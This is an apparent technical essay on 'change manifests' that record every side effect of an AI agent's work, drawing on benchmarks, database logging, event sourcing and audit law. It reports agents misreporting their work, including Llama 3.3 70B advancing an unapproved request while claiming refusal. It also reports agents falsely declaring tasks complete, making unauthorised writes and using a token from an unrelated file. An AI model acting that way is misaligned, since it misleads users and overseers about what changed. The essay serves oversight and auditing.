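Reading the agent's own account would not have been a reliable substitute either. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B advanced the unapproved request while reporting that it had refused. Khurdi had expected other models to do this too, but they rarely did. Two models, chosen beforehand to test this expectation, damaged the records in 16 runs but reported refusing in only one of them.

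Khurdi's repeated runs are evidence against comparing states only during testing and trusting the agent afterwards. No model caused damage on every attempt at any task. For the 13 pairs of model and task in the main sample that produced any damage, a single test run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. In a separate sample the figure was 57.5%, but that sample had only five pairs, and Khurdi had set a minimum of eight. Claude Opus 4.6 damaged the change-request records in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Khurdi wrote the tasks to provoke damage, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work, but they suggest comparing the state before and after each real task.

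### Wrong, missing and extra changes

Li and colleagues built Thinkingbox, an environment with 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, banking IT, and IT and HR support. At the end of a run, it extracts the side effects *e* from the initial state, the final state and the record of the run. Several checks written for that task then decide the verdict:

*V* = *c*₁(*s*, *e*, *ρ*) × *c*₂(*s*, *e*, *ρ*) × … × *c*ₘ(*s*, *e*, *ρ*)

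Here *s* is the final state and *ρ* is the record of the run. Each check returns 1 or 0, so one failed check fails the run. In one type of task, an employee asks an assistant to enrol her in the onboarding courses she hasn't yet joined. The run fails if a course is missing, if the agent enrols her twice in the same course, or if it closes her onboarding ticket before she has finished. A goal check would probably cover the missing course but not the duplicate enrolment or the early ticket closure.

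Someone has to write these checks for each task, which is reasonable for 507 tasks but not for every request a user might make. A manifest therefore has to work without them and show the user every change. This list can be useful even when every tool call succeeds. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 10.3% of a model's failed runs ended with a write that succeeded but left the wrong result, such as an incorrect status or a change to someone else's record.

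A wrong value can be very hard to see. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark of 420 office tasks, describes a user who comes back from leave and asks an agent to turn off her automatic email reply. The agent finds her two mail accounts, picks the active one and calls the right tool, but it sends the setting as the text "False" instead of the logical value false. Software commonly treats any text that isn't empty as true, so the automatic reply stays on. The tool returns no error, and the agent reports success, quoting the stored value as proof.

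OfficePrism detects this because it compares the agent's final state, including the type of each value, with the state a reference solution produces. A manifest could easily miss it. An entry reading "Automatic reply: True → False" would look correct to the user, and a program that converts all values to text in step 4 would erase the difference. The program should therefore keep each value's type, and for a setting like this it should also check with the mail service whether automatic replies are on.

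Free text causes the opposite problem, since two good emails rarely contain the same words. For the 104 tasks that involve writing text in Chinese, Liu and colleagues exclude the wording of 24 fields from the exact comparison and have a language model check it for invented facts, omitted details and text about the wrong subject. A benchmark needs a judge of this kind because it has to produce a verdict, but a manifest can show the old and new text side by side and let the user judge.

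### Subtracting what the user authorised

SABENCH, the benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, doesn't start from two copies of the state. It reads the successful writes from the log of tool calls and subtracts the authorised ones, as in the client review. In full, the formula is:

CD(*τ*) = set(*W*(*τ*)) ∖ (*A*explicit ∪ *A*implicit)

CD stands for collateral damage, *τ* is the run, and *W*(*τ*) is its sequence of successful writes. *A* consists of what the user authorised and the permitted bookkeeping. A program checks the goal by replaying the writes in order on a copy of the starting state, so anyone with the published logs can recompute every verdict without access to a live mailbox or calendar.

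Because the formula works from writes instead of states, it also counts writes that the agent later reverses and misses effects that the software adds by itself. Each write lists the fields that changed but not their new values, so an agent that moved the client review to the wrong hour would stay within *A* and fail only the goal check. The formula also turns the sequence of writes into a set, so an agent that sent the same authorised reply twice would have no collateral damage.

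The 201 tasks come from 47 templates. Each one contains one of four traps:

- an ambiguous request, such as one to forward an email when two emails fit the description;
- a lookalike that the agent could mistake for the right object;
- a change that might spread, such as rescheduling a meeting with outside guests;
- a related object that invites extra work, such as an open ticket about the same complaint.

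Eleven models attempted each task once.

| Runs counted | Share with an unauthorised write |
|---|---|
| All runs | 15.2% |
| Ambiguous tasks | 38.8% |
| All other tasks | 8.4% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 12.8% |
| Runs that reached the goal, without ambiguous tasks | 4.1% |
| All runs, counting only writes visible to outsiders | 7.6% |

On the tasks with clear instructions, 145 runs contained an unauthorised write, and 85 of these also failed to reach the goal. A goal check would therefore have flagged more than half of the 145, but for missing the goal rather than for the unauthorised write. A person who then repaired only the failed task would leave the unauthorised write in place.

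A model's completion rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised writes. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of its runs and made unauthorised writes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% and made unauthorised writes in 23.9%. The lowest rate of unauthorised writes was 5.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the highest was 25.9%, for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Several newer models have appeared since, including some that Li and colleagues tested, so these numbers shouldn't be used to choose a model today.

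Agents also made unauthorised writes more often when the target object was linked to other data. They did so in 22.1% of runs where the object belonged to a series or thread and 21.0% where related records existed in another tool, compared with 9.4% where the object stood alone. On tasks with clear instructions, 103 of the 148 unauthorised writes affected an object that the user hadn't authorised the agent to change at all. These results suggest that a program with too little time to copy everything should copy the objects linked to the target first.

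Prompting agents to ask before writing to outsiders or to anything the user hadn't named reduced unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but those models completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks. SABENCH doesn't simulate the conversation after an agent asks a question, so the agents might have finished some of those tasks if a real user had answered. Telling agents to list all intended writes first reduced task completion less, but it clearly helped only Qwen 3.5 Plus, whose unauthorised-write rate fell from 24.3% to 13.0%.

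### Where people draw the line

All of these percentages depend on what the benchmark's designers put into *A*, so they recalculated the overall rate under looser rules. When they permitted routine updates to tickets that the user had already authorised the agent to change, only 12 of the 421 unauthorised writes were removed, which left the rate at 15.2%. Permitting any extra change to an authorised object lowered the rate to 13.3%. Counting only changes that outsiders could see halved the overall rate, to 7.6%. The models ranked in roughly the same order under each rule, so the choice of rule affects the measured size of the problem more than the comparison between models.

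The benchmark was sometimes stricter than the outside annotators, but never more lenient. A majority of them considered 6 of the 58 flagged writes in the sample authorised, and no majority objected to any of the 48 writes that the benchmark permits. A rule-based list of collateral changes will therefore probably include some that the user would have approved. This is tolerable in a manifest, because approving an entry takes a second.

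A majority thought the agent didn't need to ask a question first in 3 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous, but thought it should have asked one in 8 of 48 tasks labelled clear. Because these disagreements with the labels were in both directions, the 15.2% could be too high or too low.

### Copies that leave things out

It is easy to anticipate that a state diff will miss reversed changes and changes in systems that weren't copied, but Khurdi found a gap that was harder to anticipate.

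The query tool Khurdi used to copy the databases returned only the first 100 rows of a table by default, without warning. If an agent had edited row 150, the copies from before and after the task would have matched because neither included that row. Khurdi now requests a very large number of rows and stops the program if a table reaches that number. The program also gives no verdict on a run whose final copy is missing. Without such safeguards, a failed copy produces an empty list of changes, the same result as a task that changed nothing.

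### When the checker is wrong

Chen found a worse fault in how tau-bench's scoring function interacted with Chen's own test software. To build the expected result, the function resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version. The verdict is still correct because the function hashes the agent's version before the reset. Tau-bench's own software reads that verdict, so it is unaffected.

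Chen's software scored each run a second time after the session ended. By then, the database contained the reference solution, so the software compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and ended the conversation would pass the database check. The software marked the database as correct in 4,194 of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean copy, the database was correct in only 2,883.

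The overall success rate, which also takes the required text into account, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each of the four agents' success rates by between 24 and 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, although its original lead was too small to be meaningful. The replay seems trustworthy, since all 33,402 tool responses exactly matched those in the original runs.

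A program that builds manifests could make the same mistake by taking its final copy after some other process has touched the data. Chen's remedy is to test the checker itself, and most of those tests suit a manifest builder as well:

- A task in which the agent does nothing should produce an empty list.
- A known edit should appear in the list.
- Building the list twice should give the same result.
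- The system should hold the same data afterwards as before.

Chen planted 21 faults in three versions of the scoring function to see whether such tests would find them. Of the 57 combinations of fault and version that demonstrably behaved differently from the correct function, the tests caught 54. The three they missed all had the same fault, a checker that hides its own errors. Chen wrote all of the faulty versions, including a reproduction of the real fault in tau-bench, so the result doesn't show how well the tests would do against unknown faults. The method also failed to transfer to a second, independently written benchmark.

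### What would have happened without the agent

The comparisons above all measure the final state against a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what counts as a change. The seven steps use the state before the task. A counterfactual baseline is the state that would have existed at the time of the final state if the agent had never run.

Suppose the shop's software was scheduled to raise the floor lamp's price to 65 euros at 10:00, and did so while the agent was working. A before-and-after comparison lists the new price as a change, but a counterfactual comparison doesn't, because the price would have risen without the agent. Now suppose the software was also scheduled to cut the wall lamp's price from 35 to 30 euros at 10:00, and the agent cancelled the cut. The wall lamp costs 35 euros before and after the task, so a before-and-after comparison of prices shows no change, although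 customers are paying five euros more than they would have without the agent.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) worked through this choice in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward according to how many possible situations its actions have put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) Σₓ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

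Here *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline and *n* is the number of possible states. *R*(*b*; *x*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from *b* to a state *x*. Breaking a vase raises the penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact, while opening a door adds little.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it may try to prevent those changes. In one of the paper's small test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once she eats it, the agent is penalized because it can no longer reach the states with sushi. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

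Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes this incentive but creates another. In a second test world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt. The paper instead compares each step with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

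A manifest doesn't reward or penalise the agent, so it can't create these incentives by itself, though a company that trained agents to keep their manifests short might create them. It still has the errors of whichever baseline it uses. In most benchmarks the two baselines are the same, because the agent works on a fresh copy of the data that nothing else changes. In an office they differ, because other people and programs change the data too, and nobody can repeat Thursday morning without the agent. The retailer could run its scheduled jobs on a second copy of the database for the same ten minutes. This would account for the floor lamp, but not for a colleague who changed her plans after seeing the agent's prices.

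The state before the task is therefore the more practical baseline for a manifest, since a program can copy it and it contains the old values. The logs can then help separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. The copies have to include plans as well as results to catch something the agent prevented from happening. In the retailer's case, the cancelled price cut would appear as a deleted row if the program had copied the table of scheduled discounts along with the table of products.

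## What transaction logs, event sourcing and audit trails offer

Comparing copies of a system's state from before and after a task doesn't show what happened in between, and a crash can prevent the second copy from being made. Databases, accounting systems and regulated archives deal with similar problems by recording each change as it happens, and manifests can use several of the same rules.

### A transfer that stops halfway

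Moving 30 euros between two accounts is a simple transaction. Both balances must change together or not at all, because a crash between the changes would lose the money.

Many databases guard against this with a write-ahead log. Under the rule in PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a database may change its data files only after it has saved a description of the change in the log. Suppose account A holds 100 euros and account B holds 50. The database writes three log records:

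1. Transfer 7 changes A from 100 to 70.
2. Transfer 7 changes B from 50 to 80.
3. Transfer 7 is committed.

The transfer counts as complete once the database has safely stored the third record, the commit record. The database can update each balance on disk at any time after saving the matching log record, so a crash can leave neither, one or both balances updated.

| Moment of the crash | Balances on disk | Commit record saved | Action on restart | Final balances |
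|---|---|---|---|---|
| After record 1, before any balance changes | A 100, B 50 | No | Cancel the transfer | A 100, B 50 |
| After A changes, before the commit record | A 70, B 50 | No | Restore A | A 100, B 50 |
| After the commit record, before B changes | A 70, B 50 | Yes | Update B | A 70, B 80 |

In the last two rows, the balances on disk are identical, but the database undoes one transfer and finishes the other. Without the commit record, a state diff would be the same in both cases.

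*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes an influential way to do the repair. On restart, the database first repeats every logged change that is missing from the disk, including those of unfinished transactions, and then reverses the unfinished ones. It also logs each reversal and never undoes one, so a second crash during the repair does no harm. Each log record has a number, and each page of data stores the number of the last change made to it, so the database can avoid carrying out an instruction such as "add 5" twice.

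An agent's manifest can use the same pair of records. Before the agent in the client review books a room, the software that runs it would save an entry such as "about to book the large room for 180 euros". It would add the booking number when the booking service confirms. If an entry has no confirmation, the outcome is unknown, and somebody should check with the booking service before the agent tries again.

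Confirmation of a change has to come from the system that holds the change. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* likens its author's lost query results to a transaction without a commit record. The author also found that a database synchronisation had been failing silently for twenty days while the agent, having seen no error message, reported that the system was working. The paper recommends keeping each command's exit code with its output, and checking the saved results or marking them as unconfirmed whenever the code indicates a failure. That would have helped with the lost query results, but not with the synchronisation, which produced no error to record.

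### Why an agent can't commit everything at once

A database can update two balances in one transaction because it controls both. Mohan and colleagues point out that when separate logs cover different pieces of data, the system needs a form of two-phase commit. A coordinator sends the commit instruction only after every participant has confirmed that it can make its change permanent.

The separate online services in the client review would rarely let an outside agent commit changes to all of them together. The agent might move the meeting, notify twelve people and then find that the room is no longer available. A manifest can give each change its own status instead of one "done" for the whole task, though it can't prevent this kind of partial failure.

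Some actions would remain a problem even with a shared commit. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides actions into three groups. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing a temporary file, need no undoing. The system must be able to undo or redo "protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates. "Real" actions, such as a cash machine paying out banknotes, can't be undone. In the client review, the budget edit could be a protected action, but sending the twelve notices was a real one.

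*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the write-ahead rule to agents. The software, developed at Amazon, saves a record of each model call, tool call and outgoing message before starting it. If the software crashes, it closes whatever the previous process left open when it restarts, and the agent continues from there. The team wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved some of the software's properties, including that it starts each pending action only once.

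These proofs cover L3M's own bookkeeping. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an effect in the outside world and the record of its result are still two separate operations. If the computer crashes after the booking service reserves the room but before L3M saves the reply, L3M's log will contain only the intention to book. The booking service must then provide a way to check whether the room is booked, or detect that a repeated request is a duplicate.

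### An account that nobody overwrites

A write-ahead log exists mainly to protect the current data, and a database can discard old log records once it no longer needs them for recovery. Event sourcing keeps the history and calculates the current data from it. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) defines the pattern as storing every change to an application's state as an event, in the order the changes happened. A program can then discard the current state and rebuild it by replaying the events.

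Suppose a small firm's account has four events, and the bookkeeper then notices that she typed 180 for the room hire instead of 108.

| Event | Amount in euros | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening deposit | +200 | 200 |
| 2. Payment to a supplier | −60 | 140 |
| 3. Payment from a customer | +80 | 220 |
| 4. Room hire | −180 | 40 |
| 5. Correction of event 4, which should have been 108 | +72 | 112 |

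The current balance is the sum of the amounts:

200 − 60 + 80 − 180 + 72 = 112

The fifth event corrects the balance without erasing the mistake. The firm can still see that the account showed 40 euros before the correction, which might explain why somebody turned down a purchase that day.

Whether a change can be reversed depends on how the event describes it. Fowler contrasts adding 10 dollars to an account with setting the account to 110 dollars. A program can reverse the addition by subtracting 10, but it can't restore the balance after the account is set to 110 unless the event also stores the previous balance. The edit to the budget cell also set a new value, so the software that records the event has to read the old value before the edit.

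A manifest should be corrected in the same way as the account, with a new entry that identifies the faulty one and explains the error. Suppose a manifest wrongly lists a colleague's budget edit as the agent's work, and the user reverses the edit. If the software later deletes the faulty entry instead, nobody will be able to tell why the user reversed the edit.

### Replaying events without repeating them

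Rebuilding an account only involves adding numbers, but replaying an agent's events could repeat their effects. Fowler warns that outside systems can't distinguish a replay from the original processing. Replaying the call that moved the client review might make the calendar send twelve more notices, and replaying the booking might reserve a second room.

His remedy is a gateway, software that sits between the application and each outside system and blocks outgoing updates during a replay. The gateway may also have to store the answers it received. If an event on 5 December used an exchange rate, a replay on 20 December needs the 5 December rate. Booking a room returns information and also changes the outside system, so during a replay the gateway has to return the old booking number without contacting the service.

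Language models add another difficulty because the same prompt can produce different replies. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* cites earlier work in which a model graded identical answers inconsistently even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. If someone gave the office agent the same request again, it might choose another room or leave the budget unchanged, so the second run couldn't establish what happened in the first.

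*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that saves every reply from a model or tool with a hash of the request. During a replay, it looks up the hash and returns the saved reply instead of calling the model or tool again. A user can also branch a run at a chosen event, change a setting and continue from there without paying again for the earlier model calls.

Nakajima demonstrated this with an agent that researches companies for investors. The run produced 671 events, including records of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced an identical log. Both runs used replies recorded in advance, so the identical logs show only that ActiveGraph processes the same replies in the same way. Nakajima doesn't claim that a live agent would repeat its decisions. He also notes that a tool that changes the outside world still does so the first time it runs.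 A branch that continues live from a point before the meeting was moved would therefore move it again and could send the notices again.

Keeping such a log seems to add little delay. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 433 recorded conversations between coding agents and their tools, with 39,870 events. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Recovery after a crash, which includes a search for actions with no recorded result, took a median of 7.4 milliseconds, and 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation. (The paper's text gives a maximum below 20 milliseconds, which fits only the replay without the search.) A model call usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so a user wouldn't notice the added delay.

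In a 15-day comparison, the new version of OpenHands also had 30 system errors per thousand conversations, down from 78 in the previous version. Wang and colleagues trace the errors that disappeared to network connections between the agent and its tools, which now run together, so event sourcing should not get credit for the drop. A more relevant feature for a manifest is that OpenHands shortens the history it sends to the model but keeps all the original events in its log, so the program that builds the manifest can still use details the agent has lost.

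An event log doesn't necessarily contain the changes that a manifest needs, though. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents only propose changes, and a separate program checks the proposals, writes the files and records events. He tried it on a web page (9 tasks, 49 events) and a medical dashboard (50 tasks, 86 events). The dashboard's log records when agents claimed and completed tasks, when tasks became ready and when phases ended, but it has no separate events for writing files. dos Santos Filho says that a reader can infer the writes from the sequence. The reader would still need the files themselves to find out what changed.

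ESAA's automatic check passed in both projects. It rebuilds the task list from the log and compares its hash with that of the stored list, so it can detect a tampered task list but not a wrongly edited file. The abstract also gives both projects the status "success", although 19 of the dashboard's 50 tasks were unfinished at the time of analysis. The design calls for recording an event before any irreversible effect, but the description of the software puts writing the files before adding the events to the log. If the software follows that order, a crash between the two steps would leave changed files with no record.

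### Who answers for a change

An audit trail records who changed what, when and under what authority. Accountants kept such records on paper, and Gray describes two of their rules. Under double-entry bookkeeping, each transfer is recorded in two entries. The 30 euros leave account A in one and reach account B in the other, and a mismatch reveals an error. The other rule is that nobody alters the books, so a bookkeeper who finds a mistake marks it and adds an offsetting entry.

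A manifest could apply a version of the double-entry check by matching the action log with the state diff. A booking call with no matching reservation suggests that the write failed, while an unmatched reservation suggests that someone else made it or that the agent used a route the log doesn't cover.

US law has similar rules for electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration requirements, such as drug manufacturing records. The regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Under the regulation, record changes also "shall not obscure previously recorded information." Operators therefore don't write the account of their own edits, and the same principle is a reason not to let an agent write its own manifest.

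Audit trails name a responsible person, which is harder to copy in a manifest. When a laboratory worker changes a test result, her login identifies someone who can explain the change. Because an agent's name identifies only a program, a manifest should also name the person who set the task and anyone who approved a particular step.

The manifest should also keep authority separate from cause. For each event, ActiveGraph stores the person or component that produced it and any earlier event that triggered it, so a reader can trace a result back to the user's original goal. In the client review, this chain would link the client's edit access to the request to move the meeting. The request caused the change but did not authorise it. If the manifest quotes the instruction that permits each change, it would show "book a bigger room" beside the reservation and nothing beside the edit access.

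Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act also requires logging, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

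This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

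An agent that only moves meetings and books rooms would normally fall outside Article 12. Even for a recruitment agent, the article requires logging events that help people monitor the system, but not specifically the old value of each changed record. A company could probably comply with a log that its engineers can read but that gives a recruiter no practical way to find and reverse a wrongful rejection.

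## What a change manifest contains

In the client review example, the user who reads that her meeting is now on Friday may still want to know what else changed, whether she asked for it, who has seen it and how long she has to reverse it. Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Review Packets Are the New Final Answer*, starts from similar questions and proposes that an agent finish with a packet of evidence, grouped by the decisions a person has to make. The packet includes commands and test results as well as changes. A change manifest covers only the changes, with one entry for each and the same fields in every entry.

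### From questions to fields

| User's question | Field | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Object and system | The item's name and identifier, and the system that stores it |
| | Action | Created, edited, deleted, sent, bought or shared |
| What was there before? | Previous and new value | Both values, with their types |
| When, and with whose access? | Time | The time according to the system that made the change |
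| | Permission used | The account, token or card behind the call |
| Did I ask for this? | Requested | The words of the request that cover the change, or "no" |
| Who else can see it? | Outside visibility | People and companies outside the user's organisation |
| Did it really happen? | Status | Proposed, attempted, confirmed, failed or unknown |
| | Evidence | The log entry, receipt or fresh read behind the status |
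| Can I take it back? | Reversibility and deadline | What a reversal would restore, and the last moment for it |
| | Undo handle | The saved value, version number or cancellation code |

The "requested" field sometimes needs more than a yes or no. Lia and Dipta sort doubtful writes into "changed" (the user asked for the action, but the agent did it differently), "extra" and "repeated". A room booked for the wrong day would be "changed". *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it. If the agent relied on an email with a wrong date, the user could then find every change that resulted from that email.

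The software has to save some undo handles before the change. L3M, the agent software that Eisenach and colleagues describe, stores a file's old contents before a tool writes to it, and groups the saved copies by turn. A program called undo stores each file change with the information needed to reverse it. It also records network calls and commands, but doesn't reverse them automatically. Later changes can affect whether a reversal works, as Waghmare and Sufi found in *Can You Undo It?* (2026).

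### The client review as a manifest

Assume that the agent worked on Thursday morning and that the review was due at 14:00 that day.

| No. | Change | Before → after | Time and permission used | Requested | Visible outside | Status and evidence | Reversal, deadline and undo handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client review moved in the calendar | Thursday 14:00 → Friday 10:00 | 10:02, user's calendar account | Yes: "Move Thursday's client review to Friday" | Yes, three guests | Confirmed by reading the event again | Possible, but may send new notices; event ID and old time |
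| 1a | Automatic notices to attendees | None → twelve notices | 10:02, calendar service | Not mentioned | Yes, three guests | Unknown: the call asked for notices to all guests, but there is no delivery record | Impossible; the user can send a correction |
| 2 | Large room booked | No booking → Friday 10:00, 180 euros | 10:03, company card | Room: "book a bigger room"; price not mentioned | Yes, the merchant | Confirmed by looking up the booking | Cancel by Thursday 18:00; booking number |
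| 3 | Room cost edited in the budget | 120 → 180 euros | 10:04, user's spreadsheet account | No | No | Confirmed by the state diff and the log | Possible, no deadline; old value |
| 3a | Fourteen dependent cells recalculated | Old and new values in a sublist | 10:04, spreadsheet software | No | No | Confirmed by the state diff | Happens when the user reverses entry 3 |
| 4 | Next-contact date edited in the client's record | Thursday → Friday | 10:04, user's client-records account | No | No | Confirmed by the state diff and the log | Possible, no deadline; old value |
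| 5 | Edit access to the agenda given to the client | No access → can edit | 10:04, user's document account | No | Yes, the client | Confirmed by reading the sharing settings | The user can withdraw access, but edits and copies remain; permission ID |

Entries 1a and 3a are downstream effects, so each is listed below the change that caused it. The notices have gone out, but software that can't read the calendar service's mail records can verify only that the agent's call requested them, so it should list them as unknown rather than leave them out.

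The last column describes what a reversal would achieve, since the name of a command can be misleading. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, for example, that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. The paper also proposes an identifier for each action, so that outsiders can question a change without access to the user's agent. The client could refer to entry 5, for instance.

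### Purchases and permissions

A purchase needs more detail than the table has room for. The full version of entry 2 might contain:

| Detail | Entry 2 |
|---|---|
| Merchant | Harbour Meeting Rooms |
| Item | Room for 20 people, Friday 10:00–11:30 |
| Amount | 180 euros, including tax |
| Payment | Company card, charge pending |
| Cancellation terms | Full refund until Thursday 18:00, no refund afterwards |
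| Booking number | HM-2291 |

A booking and its charge may need separate statuses. A merchant can reserve a room immediately and take the money days later, so a confirmed booking is not evidence of a completed payment.

Permissions also need two kinds of entry, one for the access that let the agent make a change, such as the user's document account in entry 5, and one for newly granted access. A new grant is itself a change, and it can outlast the task. If both appeared under "permissions", the user might assume the agent had needed the client's edit access to do its job.

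An entry for a new permission should give the recipient, the object, the level of access, any end date, and whether the recipient can share the access. This also applies to access that an agent obtains for itself, such as a new token. The agent at PocketOS did not grant anyone access, but the permission-used field would have shown that it used a token from an unrelated file.

### A payment that times out

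Suppose the agent tries to pay for the room and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The payment was *proposed* while the agent was preparing it, and became *attempted* when the software sent the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes holding back file changes until the user accepts them, and those changes are also *proposed* until then. The payment will be *confirmed* if the payment service's record shows the charge, and *failed* if there is proof that the attempt has ended and can't take effect later. After the connection drops, there is evidence for neither, so the manifest must list the payment as *unknown*.

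*Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), a proposed internet standard, similarly separates the record that software sent a request from the record of the observed result, so that nobody can present an attempt as a completion. A success message on the screen isn't enough to confirm a change. In one *LiveUIBench* (2026) test, a user asked for medium priority and the app acknowledged the update and displayed "Normal", but the saved record had low priority.

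Recording the payment as failed could lead an agent to pay again. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested such mistakes by separately varying whether a database step had taken effect and whether the agent's record listed it as a success. When the step had added a row but was recorded as a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51.25% of continuations, compared with 3.75% when it was correctly recorded as a success. The false record also stated that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference, and the result for GPT-5.5 was inconclusive. Agents also did worse when a step that had not taken effect was recorded as a success, completing 28.46% of tasks, compared with 45.38% when it was recorded as a failure.

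A lookup settles the question if it finds the payment. If it finds nothing, the attempt may have ended without effect, the payment may still be processing, or it may have gone through without appearing in the lookup yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, define when a retry is justified:

retry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = protected(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): [ended(*w*) ∧ no effect(*w*)]

Here *a* is the proposed retry, *o* is what the agent has observed and *c* is what the service guarantees. *W* is the set of situations consistent with both. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that repeating the request can't act twice, or if the first attempt has ended without effect in every situation in *W*. The number of payments after a lookup finds nothing would be:

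| Next step | First attempt ended without effect | Still processing | Paid, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a changed key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The key in the table is an idempotency key, an identifier that the software sends with the first request so that the service won't act again if the request is repeated with the same key. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, simulated a billing service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. If a request repeats a key with the same details, the service returns the original charge. If the details differ, it rejects the request. The protection lasts only while the service stores the key, which is 24 hours in the RetryBench scenario.

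Li ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, most of them with faults of this kind. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still processing, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this if there is no known limit on the delay. Until a late payment appears, it looks exactly like one that never happened. So an agent that would eventually retry a missing payment will also retry a late one if the delay is long enough. Keys avoid the problem. When every write accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate.

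The manifest entry should store this original key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calculates keys as follows:

*k* = hash(agent, action type, content, time period)

If the software recalculated the key for a retry in the next time period, it would get a different one and lose the protection. Models can also make the mistake of changing the key between attempts. Li found an agent that added "-retry1" to its key before trying again.

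Once a lookup finds the payment, the entry should read "unknown at 10:03, confirmed at 10:06", so the earlier status remains visible. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) has the same rule for failed attempts, which stay in the history when a retry succeeds. Blocked attempts belong in the history too. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. An entry for the sent email alone would omit the block and the approval.

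### Unfinished calls in mast

mast's *effects* (2026), a package for open-source agent software, puts much of this into practice. Its log contains an intent record for each tool call and a completion record for each response, and the package matches them by session, invocation and call identifier. It calls an intent with no completion "dangling" if the call could have changed something. After an interruption, the package refuses further calls of this kind until an operator acknowledges the dangling one.

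The acknowledgement lifts the block but doesn't supply a result. The software must not invent a "failed" response, because that would falsely indicate that the effect did not happen. It may invent an error for an unfinished read, since a read has no outside effect. The package treats any tool it doesn't recognise as capable of changing something.

Mast can't detect a dangling call to a tool that has the same name as one of its specialist agents. It also counts a call as dangling only if there is no response at all. If a payment tool returned "timed out" as an ordinary error, that would count as a response, so a manifest builder also has to treat the outcome of a call as unknown when the error is ambiguous. The package was published in August 2026 and isn't in mast's latest version, so it is better evidence of a workable design than of current practice.

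### Who writes the entries

In the simplest design, the agent fills in the manifest, but better fields don't make the agent's list reliable. Li's agents had to complete a final report that included a list of uncertain operations. In 1,279 runs with duplicates, the agents reported the task as completed 90% of the time, and in 80% of the runs they both reported completion and listed no uncertain operations.

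The user could instead fill in a short form after the run, such as Steven Workflow Demo's *Agent work receipt* template. One of its headings is "Files The Agent Said It Read", so the completed note still relies partly on the agent's account, and the template warns that the note doesn't prove the agent was correct.

A program can also generate the list from logs. The panel in Inkeep's *Agent activity* groups an agent's edits by file, shows the time and changed text of each edit, and lets the user undo the latest edit or every edit in a file. Such a list contains only what was logged, so it lacks the agent's reasons and any change the log missed.

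Readers may not notice that a log is faulty. In *Hearsay* (2026), the best model detected half of the alterations to agents' records, and a panel of people detected a third. The study also describes a second record, kept outside the software that runs the agent. Comparing the two records reveals missing and invented entries.

A hybrid design lets the model explain entries that it can't add or delete:

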